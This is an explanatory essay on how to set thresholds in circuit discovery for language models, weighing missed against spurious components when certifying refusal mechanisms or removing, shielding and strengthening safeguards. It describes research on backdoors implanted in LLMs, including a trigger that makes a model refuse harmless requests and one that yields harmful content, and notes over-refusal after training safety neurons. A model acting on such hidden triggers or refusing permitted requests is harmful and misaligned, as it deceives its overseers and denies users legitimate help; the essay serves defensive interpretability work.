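# Setting circuit discovery thresholds by the cost of missing a safety-relevant component

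## Circuits, component scores and the threshold

Circuit discovery is a part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the internal parts of trained neural networks to try to work out which algorithms they run. A circuit discovery method takes a network and one behaviour, such as picking a grammatical verb or refusing a dangerous request, and returns a small subset of the network's components, called a circuit, that carries out the behaviour. Most methods score every component by how much it contributes to the behaviour, then keep the components whose scores exceed a threshold.

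The threshold matters when somebody wants to rely on the result. Suppose an auditor has to certify the mechanism behind a language model's refusals and has used a discovery method to score about 32,000 internal connections. When the connections are sorted by score, the first dozen almost certainly belong to the mechanism and the last 20,000 almost certainly don't, but the scores in between fall gradually, with no obvious gap where the auditor could set the threshold. A high threshold leaves out connections that do belong (missed components), and nobody will inspect those. A low threshold includes connections that have nothing to do with refusal (spurious components), and the auditor wastes time on them or, worse, interferes with them.

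No published work on circuits appears to set the threshold by weighing the cost of missing a relevant component against the cost of including an irrelevant one. Such a rule has to come from ordinary decision theory and use figures that researchers collected for other purposes, mostly to compare methods. Using those figures requires knowing where the scores come from.

### The network as a graph

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from a shared running sum called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Because the stream is a sum, any component can in principle read what any earlier component wrote, as Tan, Maynard and colleagues explain in *Can Graph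 Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026).

A model can be represented as a graph whose nodes are heads and blocks, with an edge from each component to every later component that can read its output. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output. Researchers can also choose finer units, such as single neurons, or split each edge into a head by whether it feeds the head's query, key or value input. These choices change the number of candidates. "Component" covers all of these units, though most published figures concern edges.

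Researchers test whether an edge matters by ablation, which means replacing the value it carries and measuring how the output changes. Hanna and colleagues do this with pairs of inputs. The clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should follow with "are" rather than "is", and the corrupted input is the same phrase with "key" in the singular. They run the model on the clean input but give one edge the value it had in the corrupted run. If the preference for "are" shrinks, that edge carried information about grammatical number. Other researchers substitute zero or the edge's average value over a dataset, but the usual objection is that both can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. The choice of corrupted input also determines which function the circuit describes. An edge that carries only the information that a verb comes next has much the same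 value in both runs, so this test won't detect it.

The same operation tests a whole circuit. Corrupt every edge outside the circuit, leave the edges inside alone, and see how much of the behaviour survives. With $m$ as the measure of behaviour, for instance the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything corrupted})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything corrupted})}$$

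A value of 1 means the circuit alone shows the behaviour as strongly as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every edge corrupted.

### Four routes to a circuit

The most direct method is to ablate each edge and measure the effect. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated what researchers had been doing by hand with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it corrupts the incoming edges one at a time and measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's output probabilities and those of the pruned graph. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the algorithm deletes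 the edge; otherwise it keeps it. The remaining edges form the circuit. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

The threshold $\tau$ is in units of divergence, so a value that works on one task has no obvious meaning on another. ACDC tests each edge against a graph it has already pruned, so the order in which it visits edges can affect the outcome, as it did in one of the ACDC paper's experiments. ACDC doesn't produce a single ranked list that can be cut again later, so a user who wants a bigger circuit has to rerun the algorithm with a smaller $\tau$. Each run is also slow because it requires one pass through the model per candidate edge, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a current software toolkit for circuit work.

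Edge attribution patching (EAP) gives up exactness for speed. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every ablation at once from gradients. The gradient says how fast the model's loss $L$ would change if the input to a node moved slightly. Multiply that slope by the distance between an edge's clean value $z_u$ and its corrupted value $z'_u$, and the product estimates what the full substitution would do:

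$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The user then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$, so the threshold here is a count.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the clean and the corrupted value, and often it doesn't. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with true ablation effects on a small model that completes Python documentation, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still beat ACDC at recovering the known circuit on two of their three tasks, so a poor estimate of size can be a decent guide to membership. But errors near the threshold do real damage. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) gives an example from indirect object identification (IOI), a much-studied task in which a model has to complete a sentence like "Ann and Tom went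 out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". One attention head of GPT-2 ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates it by a factor of 4.4. The reference circuit has 20 heads. An auditor who somehow knew the right size and cut there would still lose one of the most important heads in the model. (A second-order correction to the estimate moves it up to 12th.)

Hanna and colleagues designed a variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), to address one source of these errors. If the gradient of the loss is near zero at the clean input, EAP gives the edge a score near zero, even when the full substitution would change the output a lot. EAP-IG instead blends the clean and corrupted inputs in several proportions and averages the gradients across the blends. Five blends were enough in practice. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six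 tasks tested.

Subnetwork Probing comes from a different line of work. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, wanted to know whether a language model already contained grammatical knowledge, and they searched for a part of it that could do a grammar task alone. They attach to each unit a mask value between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and train the mask values by gradient descent while the model's own weights stay fixed. The objective is

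$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{expected share of units left on}$$

Conmy and colleagues adapted the method to circuits. They replaced the task loss with the KL divergence from the full model and let the mask blend clean with corrupted activations instead of switching units to zero. At the end, they rounded each mask value to 0 or 1. The penalty $\lambda$ acts as a threshold by setting how much extra divergence the user will accept to drop one more unit. Of the four methods, this one comes closest to a cost-based threshold, but it trades off circuit size against how closely the circuit matches the full model, and neither measures the harm from a missed or spurious component.

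### Counting the two errors

If the true circuit is known, each cut sorts the candidates into four groups: true components included, spurious components included, true components missed, and spurious components excluded. In an invented model with 100 edges, 6 make up the true mechanism, so the base rate, the share of candidates that are true, is 6%. Suppose a method ranks the six true edges at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 and 40.

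| Edges kept | True | Spurious | Missed | Rightly left out | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 88 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 79 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 6 | 34 | 0 | 60 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Recall is the share of the six true edges that the circuit contains. Precision is the share of the circuit's edges that are true. The false-positive rate is the share of the 94 irrelevant edges that the circuit contains. As the threshold falls, recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually drops. Going from 10 edges to 20 adds one true edge and nine irrelevant ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the table does not show.

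Each row is one operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cut. The area under it (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen irrelevant one. This ranking scores 0.92, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. The precision-recall curve is less favorable. If the list is cut at six edges, the size of the true circuit, only three of the six are right. The two curves differ because irrelevant edges are so numerous. Fifteen spurious edges make up three quarters of a 20-edge circuit but only 16% of all the irrelevant edges. On a precision-recall curve, a random ranking sits at the base rate, 0.06 here, which makes a method's failures much easier to see.

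The example is realistic. In the test models of Tan and colleagues, where the true circuit is known by construction, the median circuit holds 5.7% of the edges. Their own graph-network method has a median AUROC of 0.946, but its median precision is 0.534 when it can keep no more edges than the true circuit has. An auditor who chose a method by its AUROC would learn little about how many edges near the threshold belong to the true circuit.

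### How researchers treat the threshold now

Researchers mostly try to avoid choosing a single threshold. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC over a range of values of $\tau$, and Subnetwork Probing over a range of $\lambda$, and reported ROC curves against circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. They warn that these reference circuits probably include some extraneous edges and lack some important ones. The sweep also showed how much the recovered circuit can depend on the threshold. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads, which push against the correct answer, and ACDC recovered them only at very small values of $\tau$, missing the whole class at moderate ones.

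People who need a particular circuit tend to set a faithfulness target. Hanna and colleagues tried circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and up to 2,000 when none of those was faithful, aiming to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges (roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small). This convention is sensible for research because smaller circuits are easier to read. But the 85% target isn't based on what a missing edge might do, and a circuit can meet it while lacking components that duplicate the work of others.

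Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, averaged the threshold away on purpose, so that it would not affect comparisons between methods. They build a circuit from a method's scores at ten sizes (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the edges), measure the faithfulness of each, and integrate over size. With $k$ as the fraction of edges kept and $f_k$ as the faithfulness at that size, they report

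$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f_k \, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f_k| \, dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio is higher when a method finds components that help the behaviour. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that oppose a behaviour may show that behaviour more strongly than the full model does. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is best at 0, when circuits match the full model, including its opposing components. CMD is closer to what a safety auditor needs, because a component that suppresses a behaviour is part of the explanation for it.

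CMD is a reasonable way to rank methods, but it is nearly useless for choosing a threshold. The integral runs over $k$ on a linear scale, so circuits with 50–100% of the edges take up half its width, while the 1–2% range that Hanna and colleagues aim for takes up a hundredth. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance below 2% of the edges and all of it above would have a CMD of 0.02, which is about what the leading methods score for GPT-2 on IOI. That method would not help an auditor who could examine only 1% of the edges.

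Averaging over thresholds does not fully remove their effect on the rankings either. Mueller and colleagues use AUROC where they know the true circuit. Tan and colleagues computed this score first from the ten benchmark sizes and then from every threshold available for each method. The ranking of the methods changed, and ACDC moved to the highest median. Part of the change may come from ACDC's coarse sweep, which supplied at most 16 points to its curve.

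A few researchers have studied which edges should fill a circuit of a given size. Keeping the top $k$ edges can produce a circuit with no unbroken path from input to output. The common remedy is a greedy search, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a 2026 study of adversarially trained models, a greedy method that kept the circuit connected raised the area under EAP-IG's faithfulness curve on IOI by 0.81 over plain top-$k$, with the same scores and edge limit.

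The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open competition on the same benchmark, produced further ideas, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another scored whole paths through the network instead of single edges. The third, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how edges are selected. They recomputed the scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign (9.1% of GPT-2's edges on IOI changed sign between samples). They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and replaced the greedy search with an integer linear program that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

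The CMD improved only slightly on GPT-2 and IOI, from 0.0308 to 0.0294, and got worse on Gemma-2, a larger model. The integer program was much better than the greedy search at maximising the total score, yet faithfulness hardly changed, which Nikankin and colleagues read as a sign that the scores do not closely match the edges' true importance. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises a related worry about the step after discovery: even if a method produces a good candidate circuit, the user still needs a measure to identify it as the better one. Even a perfect selector would not answer the auditor's question, because the integer program takes the maximum number of edges as an input, and in the competition that number came from the organisers' list of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50%.

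## What counts as missed and what counts as spurious

The six true edges in the invented example were stipulated, but in a real model, which edges are true depends on what the circuit is for. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which mapped the IOI circuit by hand, illustrates this with a model that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, side by side. Either can produce the right answer alone. A researcher who wants a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only $C_1$, so every edge of $C_2$ is spurious. An auditor who wants everything in the model that can produce the behaviour needs both, so a circuit without $C_2$ misses half the mechanism. The researcher and the auditor would therefore count different errors even with the same scores and threshold.

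Wang and colleagues call the auditor's requirement completeness. A circuit $C$ is complete if it keeps behaving like the full model $M$ whichever of the circuit's components $K$ one knocks out of both:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the right name and the wrong one. If a circuit contains only $C_1$ and $K = C_1$, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly through $C_2$, so the incompleteness score is large. When $K$ is empty, the formula gives the ordinary faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful. Their IOI circuit of 26 attention heads did much better on faithfulness than on completeness. It reached 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, but a greedy search for knockout sets with high incompleteness found some that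 scored up to 3.09.

Safety work usually needs the complete circuit, because other components may still produce a dangerous behaviour after a developer disables one circuit for it.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace the difference to how edges combine where they meet. At an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all of its inputs are present. At an OR gate, any one input is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount. To check this, they built a one-layer transformer with two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, that output constants, and changed the activation function to get each gate. The outputs are:

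| Gate | Both heads on | Only $A_2$ on | Only $A_1$ on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Noising starts from the clean run and corrupts one activation at a time, so it compares the "both on" column with the middle two. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one clean activation at a time, so it compares "both off" with the middle two. At the AND gate, noising shows that both heads matter and denoising shows no effect from either. At the OR gate, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, had worked through the same two cases and warned that the procedures are not symmetric, since noising tests whether an activation is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

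Chen, Yang and colleagues state as a corollary that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Most discovery methods, including ACDC and EAP in their usual form, rely on noising.

Their other corollary concerns which edges a circuit needs. In their toy circuit, $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed $B_1$ through an AND gate, $A_3$ and $A_4$ feed $B_2$ through an OR gate, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ add up at $C$. That makes six edges. The smallest faithful circuit has five, because it can do without one of the two OR edges. The smallest complete circuit also has five, but it keeps both OR edges and drops one of the AND edges. In general:

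- The smallest faithful circuit needs every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge of each OR gate.
- The smallest complete circuit needs every OR edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge of each AND gate.

"Complete" here means that removing the circuit destroys the behaviour, which is a weaker demand than Wang and colleagues make. Their criterion includes faithfulness, so it requires all six edges. (Taken literally, cutting the two edges into $C$ would also destroy the behaviour. The corollary treats each gate separately and assumes that it feeds the output directly.)

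Suppose a method returns the five-edge faithful circuit. A researcher who wants a minimal reproduction of the behaviour finds no errors, but an auditor who wants all six edges counts the omitted OR edge as missed, which gives a recall of 5/6. If the method returns all six edges instead, the auditor finds no errors, but the researcher counts that OR edge as spurious, which gives a precision of 5/6.

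### More than one right answer

A behaviour can have more than one faithful circuit, because any one input edge is enough to activate an OR gate. A behaviour that runs through ten OR gates with two inputs each has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ smallest faithful circuits, so a precision figure computed against one of them depends partly on whether the discovery method happened to choose the same edges.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a much more extreme case. They trained masks to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2 and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. Each gets every example right with all other edges set to zero. If the smaller circuit were the reference, the larger one would have a precision of 7% and a recall of 8% despite doing the task perfectly. Removing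 either circuit cuts accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other remains. So a circuit can pass a removal test and still omit most of another circuit that can do the task.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that such rival circuits are part of the model's normal operation. A flexible search may also assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by scrambling the weights of a small model so that it no longer showed the behaviour. Mask training with zeroed activations still improved its score on the scrambled model, which suggests it is somewhat prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

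More ordinary forms of redundancy seem to be common. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports the share of a circuit's edges that matter individually. For IOI circuits, the median was 0% in models with their original weights and 15% in models trained further to concentrate the circuit. When no edge matters individually, some may well be spurious, but they can't all be, since together they do the task.

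The list of true components also depends on what replaces an ablated activation and on which prompts define the behaviour, so an auditor has to settle both before counting errors. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. The literature review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for IOI yield systematically different circuits.

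### Combining noising and denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both interventions and combining the results. In ACDC, they add the divergence an edge causes in the clean run to the divergence it causes in the corrupted run, and compare the sum with $\tau$. In EAP, they add the two runs' gradient scores. For mask training, they learn one mask per intervention and average them, because training a single mask on both objectives can make the gradients conflict.

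Comparing the noising and denoising circuits also sorts the edges by gate. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the thresholds produce circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit left out, and these will look like AND edges.

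When Chen, Yang and colleagues applied the sorting to IOI, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect a repeated name, while AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. This is roughly what we would expect if the OR edges are interchangeable copies.

They then compared the circuits on GPT-2 small, using IOI, the task about the years of a war, and a grammatical agreement task, at six sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, removing the combined circuit damaged the behaviour noticeably more than removing the noising circuit, and the gap was widest for EAP. Faithfulness was about the same for ACDC and mask training but clearly better for EAP. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits from mask training, two noising circuits differed by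 about 90 more edges on average than two combined circuits did. The difference was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP.

Completeness improved partly because the denoising objective is close to the removal test used to measure it. The objective selects edges that make the output look corrupted when they alone are corrupted. Faithfulness did not suffer, which is more informative because the extra OR edges had to displace others from a circuit of fixed size. Chen, Yang and colleagues concede that equal faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and the circuits may not be better for someone who only wants to reproduce the behaviour.

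### Misses that a lower threshold does not recover

In the toy OR gate, the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the sum of the two heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With both heads on, $x = 2$ and the function is flat, so the gradient is zero. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of zero, the same as an edge unrelated to the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues conclude that gradient-based scoring with noising detects no edge of an OR gate.

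Lowering the threshold is then nearly useless. Suppose that in the 100-edge model, four of the six true edges rank 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th, while the other two are inputs to an OR gate and tie at zero with everything below rank 7. Two of the remaining 93 edges are true, so each edge the auditor adds has about a 2% chance of being one of them, and the ranking doesn't improve those odds.

ACDC has a milder version of the problem. It deletes the first OR input it tests, because the gate still works with the second, and then keeps the second because the gate now depends on it. Conmy and colleagues saw this in their own toy model. No positive value of $\tau$ prevents the first deletion, because removing that edge doesn't change the output.

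There are two kinds of miss. In a threshold miss, the component's score is informative but the threshold is too high. For example, attribution patching ranked one attention head 27th instead of 7th. A somewhat larger circuit would include it, but also more spurious components. In a scoring miss, the method gives a true component the same score as an irrelevant one, so lowering the threshold adds spurious components and recovers true ones only by chance. Weighing the harm of missing a component against the harm of including a spurious one can help set a sensible threshold for threshold misses, but scoring misses require a different measurement.

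Real components rarely form perfect gates, so many misses will fall in between. Removing one input of an approximate OR gate changes the output slightly, so its edge gets a small score that may or may not be distinguishable from noise.

### Heads that work against the behaviour

Wang and colleagues speculate that the two negative heads in the IOI circuit hedge the model's predictions, which limits its loss when it is wrong. These heads are true components of a circuit that has to match the model, but if the circuit only has to perform the task, they are worse than spurious because they reduce its performance.

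ACDC recovered the negative heads at very small thresholds when it used KL divergence, which penalises a removal for any change from the full model's output. When ACDC optimised logit difference instead, Conmy and colleagues found that it missed the negative heads at every threshold, because removing one improves that metric. With KL divergence at $\tau = 0.0575$, it returned nine heads, all in the published circuit and none negative. At $\tau = 0.00398$, about a fourteenth of that value, it returned a circuit of 443 edges that included the negative heads but also a number of heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented.

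The same heads are therefore a scoring miss under one metric and a threshold miss under another. EAP avoids this blind spot because it ranks edges by absolute score.

Faithfulness does not reliably reveal missing components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the full behaviour, and they call this an unsolved problem. Wang and colleagues, for example, built a simpler IOI circuit without the negative heads and a group of backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of the circuit they proposed was off by 0.46. An auditor who chose by faithfulness would have picked the simpler circuit, although knocking out random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete.

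### Backups and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and the researchers knocked them all out at once to check that they had found every one. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. The researchers added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as backup name movers. They suspected that the model had learned to compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

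McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from other attention layers that contributed more, and the rest came from late MLPs that suppressed the leading answer less than they normally do.

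Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single heads, several model families and general text. They measure self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct answer's logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Repair was incomplete on average and very noisy. It varied between heads and between prompts for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

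Self-repair causes a threshold miss for the head that normally performs the task. With 70% repair, ablation shows only 30% of the head's direct contribution, so a threshold that ignores repair would be more than three times too high. Heimersheim and Nanda expect the remaining 30% to be visible in most cases. But there is no standard correction, because Rushing and Nanda's data rule out a fixed repair rate.

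The backup itself is harder to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant component. Any score based on those quantities is then the same for both, so no threshold can separate them. Although backups resemble OR gates, denoising may not help either, because it restores a head's activation from the clean run, when the backup was idle.

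Their method needs a set of primary components $S$ that the analyst already knows. It ablates each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed, and scores the growth in its effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } S \; - \; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } S$$

With the three name movers as $S$, the score found the eight documented backups among 141 heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. Average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, was 0.557 for the first and 0.098 for the second. A random ranking would get about 0.057, so by this measure the best intact-model score was barely better than chance at finding the backups, which is the task that matters to an auditor.

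EAP-IG did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.581. This is a little surprising because, in theory, it should handle the toy OR gate. Its blends fade both inputs together, and the gate's output starts to change once their sum drops below 1. Backup heads that stay idle until another head fails seem to pose a different problem from the OR gate.

Conditional scoring can fail when it starts from the wrong primary heads. When Gong and colleagues used other sets of three heads that did similar damage in place of the name movers, AUROC fell to 0.40, below chance. An auditor who misses the primary heads will therefore probably miss their backups too. Even with the right primaries, adding the recovered heads to the circuit only reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

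It isn't clear how many behaviours have such backups. Researchers have also reported redundancy among the features behind refusal, so an auditor of refusals shouldn't assume it is unique to IOI. By contrast, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direct search for a backup that found almost nothing. The researchers removed the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on a task about living and non-living things, then reran EAP-IG on what remained. The circuits it found had close to zero faithfulness in all four models. This is decent evidence against a strong, compact backup for this task, but the search could have missed one that is spread over many edges or appears only on different prompts.

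## What each error costs in certification and in steering

How much a missed component matters depends on what somebody does with the circuit. An auditor may want to certify that a behaviour runs only through components that people have inspected. A developer may want to remove a harmful mechanism, shield a safeguard while the model learns something else, or strengthen a safeguard by training only its circuit. Either error can occur in each of these uses, with different results:

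| Use | A missed component | A spurious component |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a behaviour | May make the certificate false | Takes up reviewers' time |
| Removing a harmful mechanism | May leave it partly working | Costs the model some unrelated ability |
| Shielding a safeguard | Lets training overwrite part of it | Stops training from changing something it should |
| Strengthening a safeguard | Leaves part of it as weak as before | Changes something unrelated |

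### Certifying a behaviour

Suppose an auditor certifies that a model's refusals depend only on the connections in a circuit, and that reviewers found nothing wrong with any of them. The circuit might be missing a connection, such as one that turns refusal off when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The certificate would then be false, and a company might release the model relying on it.

Reviewers are more likely to notice a spurious component than a missed one. If they examine a spurious component, they may well find that it has nothing to do with refusal and remove it from the list. A missed component was never on the list, so reviewing the list more carefully won't reveal it. I think this is the best argument for a low threshold in certification, though it holds only while the list is short enough for reviewers to get through.

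### Removing a harmful mechanism

The clearest examples are backdoors, behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only when the prompt contains a trigger. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) implanted three backdoors in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B, then tried to remove them. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, another made it produce harmful content, and the third made it mislabel news stories when they were paraphrased as poetry. They found the circuits by training masks, mostly over single neurons, much as in Subnetwork Probing.

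The refusal backdoor in Llama gave the best result. Removing 0.42% of the model's neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0% on prompts like those used in the search, and from 100% to 0.4% on a different dataset. On average, the model kept over 99% of its performance on three benchmarks of general ability. Its score fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 68.8% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

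The poetry backdoor was harder to remove. After the researchers cut out 0.14% of Llama's neurons, it still worked on 15.2% of triggered prompts like those used in the search and on 30.1% of those from the other dataset. We would expect roughly this result if the search had missed some components, but we can't tell from success rates how many it missed.

Another comparison shows both errors. When Yu, Fu and colleagues searched for the refusal backdoor among whole attention heads instead of neurons, removing the circuit they found left the backdoor working on 14.4% of prompts from the other dataset, but the GSM8K score didn't fall. Searching among heads and MLP neurons together reduced attack success to 1.6% after removal, but the GSM8K score fell to 65.1%. A developer choosing between these two circuits would have to decide whether disabling more of the backdoor justifies the loss of maths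 ability.

Yu, Fu and colleagues report behaviour on test prompts but not recall, because nobody knows the true circuit. So we can't tell from the 0.4% figure what share of the backdoor's components they removed. They also found a circuit of about 1.7% of Llama's neurons that can carry out the refusal backdoor alone. Since they removed only 0.42% of the neurons, at least three quarters of that circuit must still be in the cleaned model. This may be harmless, because the model could need many of those neurons to write any text at all. But anyone certifying that the backdoor was gone would have to check, and unlike the researchers, they wouldn't know the trigger.

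### Shielding a safeguard

Fine-tuning can damage safeguards even when the training data is harmless, a finding that *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) attributes to several studies. Developers therefore protect safeguards, most simply by freezing their components so that training can't change them.

Yu, Fu and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in each of their two models, then fine-tuned the models on a dataset of helpful answers. The table shows how often the models responded harmlessly to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

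| | Before training | After ordinary training | After training that used the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.5% | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 100% | 97.6% | 99.2% |

The last column averages 96.5%, which matches the "safety retention" reported for shielding. The average loss was about 0.8 percentage points with the circuit and 3.6 without it. GSM8K scores were about a point higher than after ordinary training, so the shield showed no sign of holding back learning.

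However, the paper describes this experiment in contradictory ways. The abstract describes excluding the circuit from helpfulness training, but elsewhere the paper credits the result to a technique that trains only the circuit. If the second description is right, the experiment provides little evidence about shielding.

Finding every safety-relevant component may not be enough to protect a model. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites an analysis in which freezing the identified safety neurons did not generally protect a model from deliberate attempts to undo its safety training. So a lower threshold might prevent accidental damage without stopping an attacker. Freezing spurious components also makes fine-tuning harder, because the model can't use frozen components to learn its new task. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes freezing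 methods as effective at maintaining baseline safety but inherently limiting to a model's adaptability.

### Strengthening a safeguard

Safety training that changes the whole model often makes it less capable, a cost that *NeST* (2026) calls a "safety tax". Training only the safeguard's circuit might avoid some of this. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tried it on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used masks to find a refusal circuit containing less than 1% of the model, then trained only that circuit to refuse harmful requests. For comparison, they trained a random set of neurons of the same size, the whole model, and a set of "safety neurons" chosen by an earlier method. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

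| Part trained | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% | 1.6% | 48.9% |
| Random set | 18.9% | 2.8% | 49.1% |
| Whole model | 17.0% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Safety neurons | 0.0% | 86.4% | 31.5% |

Over four training runs, an average of 5.5% of harmful requests succeeded after circuit training, compared with 20.3% after training random sets, so the circuit clearly helped. But training random sets still achieved about two thirds of the circuit's improvement, even though those sets presumably left out nearly all of the circuit. Missing part of the circuit therefore seems to do fairly little harm in this use. The developer can also measure the result and train again.

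The last two rows show the harm that training the wrong components can cause. Training the whole model made it refuse many more harmless requests, and training the "safety neurons" made it refuse almost everything and lose much of its maths ability. Training the random set did little harm by comparison, so the damage depends on the choice of extra components as well as their number.

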